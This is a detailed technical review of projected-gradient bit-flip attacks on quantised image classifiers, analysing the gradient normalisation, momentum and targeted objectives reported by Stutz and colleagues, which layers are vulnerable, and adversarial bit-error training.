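The infinity norm ‖g⁽ˡ⁾‖∞ is the largest absolute value among the entries of the layer's gradient. Dividing the gradient by this norm scales the entry with the largest absolute value to 1 or −1 and preserves the signs and relative sizes of all entries. A layer's biases are treated as a separate layer and divided by their own largest absolute value. The attack then adds γĝ instead of γg to the floating-point copy u.

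### Other ways to rescale a gradient

An attacker could also keep only the signs of the gradient, or divide by a different norm. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute entries, and the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. For a layer with the gradient (0.4, −0.2, 0.1, 0), the four methods give:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Signs only | (1, −1, 1, 0) |
| Infinity norm | (1, −0.5, 0.25, 0) |
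| L2 norm | (0.87, −0.44, 0.22, 0) |
| L1 norm | (0.57, −0.29, 0.14, 0) |

Sign updates are poorly suited to a bit budget. The projection keeps the ε largest weight changes, but after one sign update from the clean weights, nearly all the changes are the same size, so size gives little basis for choosing which to keep.

All three norms preserve the ranking of weights within a layer, but they differ in how layer size affects the step. In a layer with a million weights whose gradients are equal in magnitude, each normalised entry has magnitude 1 under the infinity norm, 0.001 under the L2 norm and 0.000001 under the L1 norm. Only the infinity norm gives the weight with the largest gradient the same step size in every layer.

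In the 2020 version of the attack, Stutz and colleagues divided the gradient by its L1 norm and then by "the corresponding maximum absolute value". If that means the maximum after the first division, the L1 norm cancels out, leaving the original gradient divided by its largest absolute value. The formula has no layer index, and dividing the whole network's gradient by one number does not change the relative sizes of the layers' gradients.

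If the network is about equally confident on all the images, high confidence shrinks the gradients of all the layers together, so rescaling the whole gradient by one number would be enough to undo the shrinkage. Per-layer normalisation also removes differences in gradient size between layers, which have other causes. Comparing the two versions would show which of these effects helps the attack, if either does.

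Neither version changes how much each image contributes, because the attack sums the images' gradients before rescaling the sum. A single misclassified image can still outweigh 95 images that the network classifies correctly and confidently. Normalisation also cannot recover a direction from a gradient that has cancelled to exactly zero. If the cancellation is only approximate, normalisation enlarges the remainder. A bias gradient of (0.00001, −0.00002, 0.00001) becomes (0.5, −1, 0.5), a large step whose direction depends on a slight imbalance in the batch.

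### Two layers with very different gradients

Suppose training has kept all weights between −0.05 and 0.05, as in one of the networks that Stutz and colleagues attacked. With 8 bits, the quantisation step is 0.05/127, or about 0.0004, so a weight that starts on a quantisation level has to move about 0.0002 to change its stored integer.

Suppose the largest gradient is 0.01 in layer A and 0.00001 in layer B, and both stay constant across updates. The table shows how many updates pass before the leading weight's stored integer changes.

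| Learning rate | Layer A, raw gradient | Layer B, raw gradient | Either layer, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 2 | 1,969 | 1 |
| 0.0001 | 197 | 196,851 | 2 |

Without normalisation, a learning rate of 0.01 would not change any stored value in layer B within the attack's 100 iterations. A learning rate of 1 would change a stored value there after 20 updates, but by then it would have pushed the leading weight in layer A to the end of its range.

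These counts assume that quantisation rounds to the nearest integer, as in the more robust scheme of Stutz and colleagues. Their ordinary scheme rounds down, so a weight exactly on a quantisation level drops to the integer below after any decrease but must rise by a full step to reach the integer above.

### Which layers receive the flips

A changed integer becomes a bit flip only if the projection keeps it. After 20 raw updates at a learning rate of 1, the leading weight in layer B has moved by one step. In layer A, any weight whose gradient is more than about 0.3% of the largest has moved further, unless it has reached the end of its range. If at least ε weights in layer A have moved further, layer B gets no flips.

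With normalisation, the weight with the largest gradient moves equally far in both layers, and a weight whose gradient is 60% of its layer's largest has the same rank in either layer. Normalisation therefore also determines how the attack divides its budget between layers.

This can waste flips. Judging by the gradient, moving the leading weight in each layer by 0.05 should add about 0.0005 to the loss for layer A and 0.0000005 for layer B. Normalisation removes this thousandfold difference from the ranking. The main CIFAR-10 network has 13 convolutional layers, 13 normalisation layers that each follow one of them, and a logit layer. If all 27 layers have both weights and biases, the attack normalises 54 separate groups. After one small update from the clean weights, the leaders of these groups tie for first place in the ranking. With a budget of 160 flips, about a third would go to these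 leaders, even in groups that barely affect the output.

On the other hand, the gradient doesn't reliably predict which bit flips are damaging. A layer with a small gradient at the clean weights may still contain damaging flips, and an attack that uses raw gradients might never try them. Attacking one layer at a time avoids the choice between raw and normalised gradients, since the whole budget then goes to that layer.

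Per-layer normalisation multiplies each layer's gradient by a positive number. This changes the direction of the step across the whole network, but a small enough step still raises the loss. Stutz and colleagues take large steps, for which an increase is not guaranteed.

### A learning rate of 1 on weights within ±0.05

Stutz and colleagues report that a learning rate of 1 works reasonably well across their networks, given enough restarts. After normalisation, this rate moves the weight with the largest gradient in each layer by 1, which is ten times the width of a range from −0.05 to 0.05. Any weight whose gradient is more than a tenth of the layer's largest moves by more than the width of that range in a single update.

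The result depends on how the quantiser treats values outside the range. The 2020 paper clips them, but the later paper's formula leaves out the clip and covers only weights already within the range. Without clipping, values converted to 8-bit integers could wrap around. For example, an update from 0 to 0.5 is 1,270 quantisation steps, which wraps around to −10 and turns an intended increase into a small decrease. An implementation also has to keep the clean network's range fixed, because flipping bits in the weights does not change the step size used to read them.

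If the quantiser clips, many weights reach the end of the range together, and the ranking then depends on how far each weight had to travel to get there. Suppose an attack raises two weights in the same layer:

| | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| Clean weight | −0.04 | 0.03 |
| Normalised gradient | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Weight after the update and clipping | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Change that the projection ranks | 0.09 | 0.02 |
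| Change after flipping the highest differing bit | 0.050 | 0.013 |
| Normalised gradient times that change | 0.010 | 0.013 |

If only one flip is allowed, the projection keeps the first weight, even though, judging by the gradient, flipping the second would do more damage. With a learning rate of 0.01, the weights would have moved by about 0.002 and 0.01, and the projection would have kept the second. Large steps therefore make the method more like a sign attack, in which the size of the gradient hardly affects which weights the projection keeps.

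Clipping may also explain why one learning rate suits networks with different weight ranges. Once a step is longer than the range, lengthening it further has no effect on weights that have already reached the end of the range. But the same learning rate does not produce the same attack on every network. Stutz and colleagues say that clipping at ±0.1 made weights up to five times smaller, which suggests that the layers with the largest weight ranges in the unclipped network extend to about ±0.5. A step of 1 equals the full range of such a layer, but is ten times the range of a layer clipped at ±0.05. Part of the difference in robustness between the two networks could therefore come from the attack's settings.

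If u accumulates updates, as in the pseudocode, large steps also make early mistakes hard to correct. If a weight's normalised gradient is 1 for ten updates, its u reaches about 10, although the stored weight has been at 0.05 since the first update. If the gradient then reverses, u takes about ten updates to return to the range. If the projection resets u instead, one reversed update can move the weight from one end of its range to the other, so the attack may oscillate.

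### The momentum update

With momentum, the update usually takes this form:

mₜ = βmₜ₋₁ + ĝₜ

uₜ₊₁ = uₜ + γmₜ

Here m is the decaying sum of gradients, which starts at zero, and β is a coefficient between 0 and 1. Stutz and colleagues borrowed momentum from attacks on inputs. They set β to 0.9 but do not write out the update.

If the gradient stays the same, the first step is γĝ, the second is 1.9γĝ and the third is 2.71γĝ. After t updates the multiplier is:

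1 + β + β² + … + βᵗ⁻¹ = (1 − βᵗ)/(1 − β)

If the gradient stays constant, momentum with β = 0.9 multiplies the step size by a factor that approaches 10. The factor reaches 6.5 after ten updates and 9 after 22. If the gradient changes sign at every update but keeps its size, the factor approaches 1/(1 + β), or about 0.53. Steps therefore become about 19 times as large under a constant gradient as under an alternating one.

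Suppose a weight's gradient alternates between 1 and −0.6 as other bits are flipped and restored. Without momentum, the weight moves up and down. With momentum, the momentum term m settles into alternating between about 2.4 and 1.6, so the weight keeps rising. This smoothing could help a bit-flip attack, whose gradient can change abruptly whenever the projection swaps one flip for another.

Momentum also carries the attack past points where the gradient changes sign. If m has built up to 10 and the gradient switches from 1 to −1, the weight keeps moving in the old direction for six more updates. This can take the attack through a poor local optimum or past a good one. Keeping the weights from the iteration with the highest loss limits the harm when the attack passes a good optimum.

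The tenfold enlargement makes it hard to tell what else momentum contributes. Stutz and colleagues attacked all layers with the untargeted loss, using five restarts with momentum and five without, all at a learning rate of 1. If their update has the usual form, the runs with momentum could take steps up to ten times as long, so any advantage could come from smoothing, longer steps or both. To separate these effects, one could run the attack without momentum at a learning rate of 10, or with momentum at a learning rate of 0.1. One could also multiply the new gradient by 1 − β, which turns the sum into an average and makes the step settle at γĝ when the gradient is constant.

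Momentum lengthens steps, but it cannot replace normalisation because it enlarges steady gradients in both layers by the same factor, so layer A's remain a thousand times larger than layer B's. In the two-layer example with raw gradients and a learning rate of 1, momentum cuts the wait in layer B from 20 updates to 7. At a learning rate of 0.01, the wait falls from 1,969 updates to 206, which is still more than the attack's 100 iterations.

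The order of normalisation and momentum also affects the size and direction of each step. If the attack normalises each gradient before adding it to the sum, steps can grow to 10γ, and iterations with small and large gradients count equally. If it sums the raw gradients and then normalises the sum, the leading weight in each layer always moves by γ, so momentum no longer lengthens the steps, and iterations with large gradients mostly determine the direction.

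### What optimisation theory proves

Most of the theory concerns normalised gradient descent, which divides the whole gradient by its L2 norm and takes a step of a chosen length. The results are about minimising a function, but they apply to maximising one if the function's sign is reversed.

Normalisation speeds up gradient ascent near a flat point, where the gradient is small. Suppose an attacker wants to raise the loss L = y²/2 and starts at y = 0.000001, almost at the minimum. The gradient is y, so with a learning rate of 0.1, ordinary gradient ascent multiplies y by 1.1 at each update and takes 145 updates to reach 1. Normalised ascent adds 0.1 each time and takes only 10 updates. The same arithmetic applies near a saddle point, where the loss rises in some directions and falls in others, once the attack is moving along a rising direction.

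*The Power of Normalization* (Levy, 2016) showed in theory and in experiments that normalised gradients are useful for a family of non-convex functions with saddle points. Its method, Saddle-NGD, also adds random noise to the steps, because the gradient is zero at a saddle point and cannot be normalised. *Revisiting Normalized Gradient Descent* (2017) also concerns fast escape from saddle points. An untargeted attack tries to raise the loss, and on an accurate network it starts close to a minimum, where the loss is flat. Escaping this region quickly should help the attack, but does not ensure that the search ends at a strong one.

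Stronger guarantees exist for quasi-convex functions. A function is quasi-convex if the points where it lies below any given level form a convex set, so in one dimension it cannot rise and then fall again. *On tracking varying bounds when forecasting bounded time series* (2023) credits Nesterov with proving in 1984 that normalised gradient descent gets within δ of the minimum of a differentiable quasi-convex function in O(1/δ²) iterations. Because normalised steps ignore the gradient's size, they don't become tiny on plateaus or huge at cliffs, as ordinary steps do.

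*Beyond Convexity* (Hazan, Levy and Shalev-Shwartz, 2015) extended the guarantee to gradients estimated from random batches of examples. The method reaches a global minimum if the function is quasi-convex and its steepness is limited near the optimum. Unlike ordinary stochastic gradient descent, it also needs a minimum batch size, because normalising the gradients of small batches can reverse the average direction. For example, if one example in ten has a gradient of 10 and the rest have −1, normalising each gradient separately changes the average from 0.1 to −0.8.

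Momentum can avoid this problem by averaging gradients over many small batches before the method normalises them. Cutkosky and Mehta (2020), in *Momentum Improves Normalized SGD*, proved that adding momentum removes the need for large batches on non-convex functions. For functions with bounded second derivatives, a slightly modified momentum formula finds a point with a gradient of norm at most δ in O(1/δ³·⁵) iterations. Such a point may be a poor local optimum, so the theorem does not rule out an attacker getting stuck.

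### Assumptions that fail under a bit budget

The untargeted attack fails the quasi-convexity condition even when the weights can be adjusted freely instead of through their bits. For the guarantee to cover maximising a loss, the points where the loss is above any given level must form a convex set. They do not in the earlier example with three images and one adjustable bias, because the loss is high at both ends and low in between. The constant-target loss is convex, and so quasi-convex, in the logit layer's weights. The guarantees therefore fit the constant-target attack better when that layer's weights are freely adjustable, although this attack needs normalisation less.

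With stored bits, the remaining assumptions fail for both attacks. The theorems on bounded second derivatives require the loss to change smoothly as the search moves, but rounding and projection make it jump wherever a flip appears or disappears. The proofs also use the gradient at the point the search has reached, whereas each attack computes the gradient at the projected weights and, in the pseudocode, applies it to u. These two points can be far apart because the projection undoes all but ε of the changes.

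Projection does not by itself prevent a convergence proof when the permitted set is convex, because moving to the nearest permitted point never takes the search further from any point in the set. The bit constraints are not convex, so projection may move the search further from some permitted points.

The guarantees also depend on step length. Normalised steps do not shrink near an optimum, so the search can settle only if the steps are short or become shorter. Stutz and colleagues use a fixed learning rate of 1 on weights that may have a range of only 0.1. They also normalise each layer separately with the infinity norm, whereas the theorems treat the whole gradient at once.

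The result on momentum and batch size concerns sampling noise, which this attack's gradients do not contain because its batch is fixed. Any benefit from momentum must therefore come from longer steps, from carrying the search past poor optima, or from smoothing the jumps that the projection causes.

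## Direct comparisons of attack settings on image classifiers

Optimisation theory gives some reasons to expect constant-target attacks to search better than untargeted ones, but its guarantees do not cover attacks with a bit budget, so only an experiment can show which does better. Stutz and colleagues ran both attacks on the same eleven image classifiers, three trained on MNIST (a standard set of handwritten digits) and eight on CIFAR-10.

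### What the 80 restarts consist of

For each network and budget, Stutz and colleagues ran 80 restarts of 100 iterations each, using 100 test images to search for bit flips. They reported the highest error from any restart on 9,000 other test images. Some runs could flip bits anywhere in the network, and others only in certain layers.

| Layers the attack may change | Untargeted runs | Targeted runs |
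|---|---|---|
| All layers | 10 (5 with momentum, 5 without) | 10 |
| Logit layer only | 5 | 10 |
| First convolutional layer only | 5 | 10 |
| Logit and first convolutional layers | 5 | 10 |
| All layers except these two | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 30 | 50 |

Each set of ten targeted runs uses every class as the target once. The untargeted runs within a set differ only in their random initial flips, except that runs attacking all layers also differ in whether they use momentum. Every untargeted run restricted to some layers uses momentum.

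On restricted layers, the comparison slightly favours targeted attacks, because it takes the highest result from ten targeted runs but from only five untargeted runs. If each run had a one-in-five chance of finding a strong attack, five runs would find at least one 67% of the time, and ten runs 89% of the time. On all layers, both kinds of attack had ten runs. But if untargeted attacks need momentum, as the paper argues, only five of the ten untargeted runs had much chance of finding a strong attack.

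A more serious limitation is that the paper's tables report only the highest error, so readers cannot use them to check Stutz and colleagues' claim that the targeted attack rarely gets stuck. An error of 91% shows that the attack worked for at least one of the ten target classes, but the other nine runs may have failed. The tables can show some cases in which every run of a kind failed, but not how often runs fail.

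### Results on the main CIFAR-10 network

The most detailed results are for two versions of the network with 5.5 million weights. One was trained normally and the other with weight clipping, which kept every weight between −0.05 and 0.05. Before any attack, their errors were 4.89% and 5.34%, respectively. The table gives the highest error after at most 320 flips.

| Layers attacked | Unclipped, untargeted | Unclipped, targeted | Clipped, untargeted | Clipped, targeted |
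|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 8.54% | 91.18% | 24.04% | 35.20% |
| Logit | 90.68% | 91.18% | 23.67% | 35.86% |
| First convolutional | 86.28% | 89.06% | 52.57% | 60.76% |
| Logit and first convolutional | 90.68% | 91.18% | 25.27% | 35.86% |
| All except these two | 6.73% | 7.46% | 5.80% | 5.61% |

On all layers of the unclipped network, the targeted attack reached 91.18% and the untargeted attack reached 8.54%, the largest gap between the two objectives in the paper.

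It might seem that raising the loss on the true labels is simply a poor way to break this network. The second row rules that out. An attacker who may flip 320 bits in any layer may put all of them in the logit layer, so every attack on the logit layer is also a permitted attack on all layers. Therefore:

highest possible error, all layers ≥ highest possible error, logit layer ≥ 90.68%

When restricted to the logit layer, the untargeted attack found flips that gave 90.68%. When it could also change the other layers, its best result was 8.54%, even with the same loss, the same budget and twice as many runs. The flips that gave 90.68% were still available, so the 8.54% result reflects a failure of the attack and gives almost no information about the network.

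The attack failed either because the search got stuck or because it found a high loss that came from a few very confident mistakes. The tables contain only errors, so they cannot show which happened. In either case, the attack would badly mislead an evaluator who relied on it.

The evaluator would also rank the two networks in the wrong order. The unclipped network looks more robust under the untargeted attack on all layers, at 8.54% against 24.04%, but it is much weaker under the strongest attack found on each network, at 91.18% against 60.76%.

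The subset argument also applies to targeted attacks. On the clipped network, the targeted attack reached 60.76% when restricted to the first convolutional layer but only 35.20% on all layers. On the first convolutional layer and the logit layer together, it reached 35.86%, exactly its result on the logit layer alone. This suggests that it put all or nearly all of its flips in the logit layer and missed the better ones in the first convolutional layer.

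### The ceiling near 91%

The unclipped network's error is 91.18% for three sets of layers, and the highest error over all attacks is also 91.18% at every budget from 160 to 640 flips. This repetition suggests that these attacks all ended in much the same state, probably with the network assigning nearly every image to one class.

The digit results support this reading. The highest error on the unclipped digit network is 91.08%. A network that answers "five" to every image would have the same error on the full standard MNIST test set, where 892 of the 10,000 images show a five, the rarest digit. The evaluation used only 9,000 images, but the match is close enough that coincidence is unlikely.

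Small differences near the ceiling are therefore weak evidence of how good the search is. The reported figure for a targeted attack is the highest error across all ten target classes. An untargeted attack that drives the network to a constant answer won't necessarily settle on the class that gives this error. The half-point difference between 90.68% and 91.18% in the logit layer is probably due only to this difference in class.

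### How often a stronger attack was available

The same reasoning applies to all eleven networks. For each one, the highest error from any of the 80 runs is a lower bound on the error that the budget allows. If an attack on all layers ends far below that bound, it did not find a much stronger attack that the budget allowed.

Besides the main architecture, Stutz and colleagues attacked two smaller CIFAR-10 architectures and a ResNet-20, a small network with shortcut connections between layers. They also attacked two networks that had been trained on such attacks. The CIFAR-10 figures are for 320 flips and the digit figures are for 160.

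| Network | Untargeted, all layers | Targeted, all layers | Highest error from any run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, unclipped | 0.48% | 0.51% | 91.08% |
| Digits, clipped | 2.30% | 0.74% | 85.09% |
| Digits, trained on attacks | 10.37% | 0.36% | 10.37% |
| CIFAR-10, 1 million weights, unclipped | 61.34% | 91.49% | 91.49% |
| CIFAR-10, 1 million weights, clipped | 59.74% | 70.16% | 75.40% |
| CIFAR-10, 1.3 million weights, unclipped | 46.96% | 91.58% | 91.58% |
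| CIFAR-10, 1.3 million weights, clipped | 58.22% | 82.60% | 82.80% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20, clipped | 35.19% | 35.57% | 64.72% |
| CIFAR-10, 5.5 million weights, unclipped | 8.54% | 91.18% | 91.18% |
| CIFAR-10, 5.5 million weights, clipped | 24.04% | 35.20% | 60.76% |
| CIFAR-10, 5.5 million weights, trained on attacks | 10.01% | 20.20% | 26.22% |

On each of the eight CIFAR-10 networks, the best untargeted attack on all layers fell at least ten points short of the highest known error. With the same number of runs, ten per network, the best targeted attack fell that far short on only two, the ResNet-20 and the large clipped network. This is the paper's best evidence that targeted attacks get stuck less often. The count of two may be too low, because the highest known error is only a lower bound on the highest possible error.

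The digit networks show no such advantage. The targeted attack fell at least ten points short on all three, and the untargeted attack did so on two. On the unclipped digit network, both attacks left the error at about half a percent, although either could raise it to about 90% by changing only the logit layer. The vanishing gradient of the untargeted loss cannot explain why the targeted attack failed here, because the constant-target gradient is large on a confident network. Searching through all the layers is evidently difficult for some other reason that affects both objectives.

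Network size may be part of the explanation. On the unclipped CIFAR-10 networks, the error under an untargeted attack on all layers falls from 61.34% to 46.96% to 8.54% as the number of weights rises from 1 million to 1.3 million to 5.5 million. When the attack may change only the logit layer, the error stays between 90.42% and 90.68%. A bigger network has more weights where a flip would be wasted, and per-layer normalisation makes the attack more likely to spread its flips out. But both attacks failed on the unclipped digit network, which has only about a million weights, so size cannot be the whole explanation.

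The subset argument also applies to budgets, because a larger budget permits every attack that a smaller one does. On one digit network trained on attacks, the highest error found fell from 86.12% with 160 flips to 84.83% with 240. The true worst-case error cannot fall as the budget grows, so even the maximum over all 80 runs sometimes misses the strongest known attack.

### Counting wins across the comparison

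Stutz and colleagues' figures contradict the claim in their supplement that targeted attacks are more successful "in all cases". The eleven networks and five sets of layers give 55 pairs of untargeted and targeted results.

| Dataset | Targeted higher | Untargeted higher | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36 | 4 | 0 |
| MNIST | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| Total | 43 | 10 | 2 |

The main text is more careful, stating that targeted attacks are "usually" easier to optimise and more effective. This fits the CIFAR-10 results well, but on the digits targeted and untargeted attacks have almost the same number of wins.

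The 55 pairs are far from independent, since they come from only eleven networks and the sets of layers overlap. Many of the differences are also tiny. The two errors are within one point of each other in 16 pairs, and in eight of the pairs where the targeted attack did better, both attacks reached about 90% error.

Large differences are more informative. Targeted attacks lead by nine points or more in 16 pairs, all on CIFAR-10, while untargeted attacks lead by that much in four pairs, all on digits. On CIFAR-10, untargeted attacks never lead by more than 2.7 points.

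The untargeted attack did much better than the targeted attack in four comparisons. On the clipped digit network, the untargeted attack reached 10.77% in the logit layer and the targeted attack 0.72%. With the first convolutional layer added, the figures were 9.90% and 0.90%. On the digit network trained on attacks, they were 10.03% and 0.37% in the logit layer, and 10.37% and 0.36% on all layers. Each untargeted result is close to one digit's share of the images, so the attack probably suppressed a single class, which takes fewer flips than making the network predict one class for every image.

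So these exceptions may reflect tight budgets more than search. The budget on the digits is also uncertain. The breakdown by layers lists the clipped digit network at 85.09% for 160 flips and 1.00% for 80 flips, whereas the paper's summary of robustness lists 85.09% for 80 flips and 88.81% for 160. If the summary is right, the digit attacks in this comparison had half the flips that the breakdown states.

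### The advantage depends on the logit layer

On CIFAR-10, the targeted attack's advantage is larger and more consistent when the attacker can change the logit layer. Three of the five sets of layers include the logit layer, which gives 24 pairs. The targeted attack does better in all 24, with a median lead of about 11 points. In the 16 pairs where the attacker can't change the logit layer, the targeted attack does better in 12 and worse in 4, with a median lead of about one point and a largest lead of just over eight.

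This pattern fits the explanation that the constant-target loss is convex in the last layer's weights but generally not in those of other layers. The support is only indirect, because the sets of layers also differ in size and in how much damage they allow. Gradient length alone would not easily explain the pattern, though, because a confident network shortens the untargeted gradient in every layer, which should give the targeted attack a clear lead in the first convolutional layer too.

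The ResNet-20 is an exception. When the two attacks can choose from all layers, including the logit layer, they are almost level, at 35.19% and 35.57%. When they are restricted to the logit layer, the targeted attack leads by 62.37% to 43.96%. The right objective evidently isn't enough if the search makes its flips in the wrong layers.

### Which layers break

Stutz and colleagues conclude that the first convolutional layer and the logit layer are particularly vulnerable. On the large unclipped network, 320 bit flips in either layer raised the error to about 90%, while 320 flips spread across the other layers raised it to at most 7.46%.

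The first convolutional layer and the logit layer together hold less than 0.1% of the weights in the large CIFAR-10 network. Based on the published architecture, the first convolutional layer has 1,728 weights (64 filters, each three by three pixels in three colours) and the logit layer has 2,560 (256 features times ten classes). Every later feature depends on the first layer, and the logit layer produces the class scores directly, so it makes sense that errors in these layers do great damage.

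Their small size also means that the flip budget covers a large share of a layer. With at most one flip per weight, 320 flips alter almost a fifth of the weights in the first convolutional layer. The digit network has only 288 weights in that layer, so 160 flips alter more than half of them. When an attack can alter so much of a layer, it matters little which weights it flips, which may be another reason why the two objectives give similar results there.

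Stutz and colleagues attribute a difference between the datasets to the size of the first layer. One of their CIFAR-10 networks has the same design as the digit network, except that its first layer has 864 weights because colour images have three channels. With 160 flips and clipping, its error reached 50.40%, compared with 85.09% for the digit network. (Their text gives 58.09%, apparently with two digits swapped.) Although they call the first layer the only difference between the two models, the models also learned different tasks from different images, and the digit network's figure may be for 80 flips. A cleaner test would vary the width of the first layer on one dataset.

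The remaining layers may be less safe than they appear. The evidence for their safety comes from searches over millions of weights, which could have missed an attack. Similar searches missed an easy attack on the same network when they were free to use the logit layer. On the two smaller unclipped CIFAR-10 networks, attacks that avoided both vulnerable layers reached errors between 37.77% and 53.96%, so the other layers are not always safe. Clipping reduced these errors to about 10% or less.

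The lesson for evaluators is to attack small sets of layers separately. Without those runs, the reported worst case for the large clipped network with 320 flips would have been 35.20% instead of 60.76%, and the unclipped digit network would have appeared almost perfectly robust.

### Normalisation and momentum

There is much less evidence on the other two settings. Stutz and colleagues write in the main text that gradient normalisation and momentum are "essential" for the untargeted attack to succeed, but in the supplement they say only that the two make the attack more effective.

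They base both statements on plots of loss and error against the number of iterations, for the large clipped CIFAR-10 network with 640 flips and the clipped network of 1.3 million weights with 320 flips. They report that the targeted attack works best overall, and that among the untargeted attacks, per-layer normalisation with momentum works best, as does restricting the attack to the first convolutional or the logit layer. They also report that the attack easily gets stuck in bad optima if the learning rate is not optimal.

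The plots measure loss and error on the same 100 images that the attack uses for its search. With so few images, sampling alone makes an error of 50% uncertain by about ten points either way as an estimate for new images. The attack can also fit these 100 images better than it fits others, so a setting that raises loss or error faster in the plots may have a smaller advantage on the 9,000 test images. Both networks are clipped, which affects how a learning rate of 1 behaves. The settings may rank differently on an unclipped network, where the untargeted attack fails most severely.

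No table in the paper isolates the effect of momentum or gradient normalisation. All 80 restarts appear to normalise the gradient, so the tables offer no comparison with unnormalised gradients. On every network, the ten untargeted runs on all layers are split evenly between two momentum settings, but the paper reports only the highest error among the ten.

The tables limit the claim, because gradient normalisation and momentum were not sufficient on one network. The untargeted attack that reached only 8.54% error there normalised its gradients, and half of its runs used momentum. Restricting the same attack to the logit layer raised the error by 82 points, far more than any numerical gain the paper attributes to normalisation or momentum.

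Showing that gradient normalisation and momentum are "essential" would require a different experiment, which would run the untargeted attack with neither, with each alone, and with both. Each version would need its own best learning rate, because normalisation and momentum both change the step length. The results should include the share of runs that come close to the strongest known attack, measured on the 9,000 images. Five learning rates and 20 restarts for each of the four versions make 400 runs. At the 15 to 20 seconds per run implied by the paper's timings, testing one network would take about two hours.

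The stated learning rate for the untargeted runs is 1 on every network, so some of their failures might disappear with tuning. The gap of 82 points on the large unclipped network may therefore overstate the difference between the targeted and untargeted objectives, although a targeted attack that works without tuning would still be more convenient.

### Age of the results and later work

Stutz and colleagues first posted the paper in April 2021 and revised it in June 2022. The networks in the detailed comparison have about 1 million to 5.5 million weights and sort small images into ten classes. The group also attacked networks trained on TinyImageNet, a harder dataset, but reported only the highest error over all attack settings, so the comparison of objectives rests on two easy datasets.

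There appears to be no published replication of Stutz and colleagues' results from 2025 or 2026. Stutz and colleagues cite Rakin and colleagues for the finding that targeted attacks are more effective. Rakin and colleagues' attack searches for bits in a different way, so their work gives some independent support for the targeted objective, but none for the claims about normalisation and momentum in projected gradient attacks.

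More recent work on targeted bit flips mostly addresses other problems. *TFL* (2026) attacks language models with floating-point weights, where flipping the first exponent bit can turn a weight into infinity and crash the program. The method therefore considers only flips that keep a weight within its layer's existing range, and ranks them with a gradient-based impact score. An 8-bit integer cannot leave its range in this way, and TFL's search has no projection step, so its results are weak evidence about the settings compared here.

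The two meanings of "targeted" also make later results harder to use. Yan and colleagues use the word only for selective attacks, and call an attack untargeted if it is meant to degrade a model's overall accuracy. An attack that forces every image into one class fits their description of untargeted better. A paper that follows this usage could therefore report that untargeted attacks need fewer flips than targeted ones without contradicting Stutz and colleagues.

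## Evidence from training against weight attacks

The comparisons on finished networks report only the best of many runs, so they cannot show how often a single run gets stuck. Training offers an indirect test because a defender usually has time for only one attack run per training step, after which the weights are corrected so that the network classifies well despite the flips. If the attack often gets stuck, many of those runs will be weak, so the resulting defence should also be weak. Stutz and colleagues trained networks against several versions of their attack, then tested each finished network with the same mix of 80 restarts.

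### A step of adversarial bit error training

Their method, adversarial bit error training, looks for weights w whose loss stays low under the worst permitted flips:

minimise over w: E[ max over v̂ of L(f(x; Q⁻¹(v̂)), y) ]

Here E is the average over training examples, and v̂ obeys the attack's usual limits on flips. The attack approximates the inner maximum, and each training step goes as follows:

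1. Clip every weight to a small range, from −0.05 to 0.05 in most of the experiments, and quantise the result.
2. Attack these weights for ten iterations, with a learning rate of 0.5 and per-layer normalised gradients.
3. Compute the gradient of the true-label loss at the attacked weights.
4. Subtract a multiple of this gradient from the unattacked floating-point weights, and discard the flips.

The targeted version changes only the second step, where it picks a class at random and pushes every image towards it. Stutz and colleagues say that attacking with every target class during training would take too much computation. A rough calculation supports this. Their CIFAR-10 networks train for 250 passes through 50,000 images in batches of 128, which makes about 98,000 steps and 980,000 attack iterations. At 0.15 to 0.2 seconds per iteration, the attacks alone take 41 to 54 hours. Attacking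 with ten targets per step would take 17 to 23 days.

Training can also break down. The loss on attacked weights is often ten or a hundred times the loss on clean ones, so the group limits every gradient entry to between −0.05 and 0.05. It starts the attacks only once the clean loss has fallen below 1.75 (random guessing among ten classes gives 2.30). Even so, the group found training very sensitive to the attack's step size, normalisation and momentum. It published comparisons of attacks with and without momentum and with and without targets, but none without normalisation.

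### Nine networks trained on digits

Stutz and colleagues trained nine networks on the MNIST handwritten digits, using three attacks and three training budgets. The table gives the highest error found with each test budget.

| Attack in training | Flips in training | 80 test flips | 160 test flips | 240 test flips | 320 test flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, no momentum | 160 | 11.63% | 21.08% | 31.71% | 61.01% |
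| Untargeted, no momentum | 240 | 66.92% | 82.83% | 85.12% | 87.98% |
| Untargeted, no momentum | 320 | 10.41% | 85.73% | 85.57% | 88.12% |
| Untargeted, momentum | 160 | 10.37% | 86.12% | 84.83% | 87.28% |
| Untargeted, momentum | 240 | 11.58% | 21.66% | 41.27% | 50.73% |
| Untargeted, momentum | 320 | 10.38% | 21.76% | 39.92% | 69.61% |
| Random target | 160 | 10.54% | 21.41% | 29.72% | 49.77% |
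| Random target | 240 | 10.10% | 19.44% | 31.23% | 51.01% |
| Random target | 320 | 10.51% | 19.72% | 31.28% | 50.77% |

With 240 test flips, six networks have errors between about 30% and 41%, and the other three are near 85%. A network trained with clipping but no attacks has an error of 90.11%, so training with attacks helped those three very little. Training seems either to work or to fail, since no network falls between the two groups.

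Momentum does not clearly help. Training with momentum succeeded at training budgets of 240 and 320 but failed at 160, while training without it succeeded at 160 but failed at 240 and 320. This is a difference of only one successful network, and the successful network trained without momentum has a lower error with 240 test flips than either of the two trained with it.

The evidence for random targets is stronger, because training succeeded for all three networks with nearly identical results. The apparent benefit depends on the comparison, though. At a training budget of 240, random targets lower the error with 240 test flips by 54 points compared with untargeted training without momentum, but by 10 points compared with untargeted training with momentum. At a training budget of 160, the gain over untargeted training without momentum is only 2 points. Targets therefore seem to make training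 more reliable without improving its best result much, as expected if targeted attacks get stuck less often.

Nine networks are too few to settle this. If the six successes and three failures were assigned to the nine networks at random, all three targeted networks would succeed 24% of the time. The test also somewhat favours targeted training, because 50 of its 80 restarts are targeted.

The paper also reports very different results for two networks that it describes as trained the same way, without momentum and on 240 untargeted flips. The network in the main text has errors of 11.58%, 28.34%, 41.66% and 71.16% at the four test budgets, while the one in the supplement has 66.92%, 82.83%, 85.12% and 87.98%. The main text's figures are much closer to those of the network trained with momentum, and match them exactly at 80 flips, so the main text may describe the training wrongly. If it doesn't,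 two networks trained the same way differ by 43 percentage points at 240 flips, and a single network per setting is very weak evidence about which setting is better.

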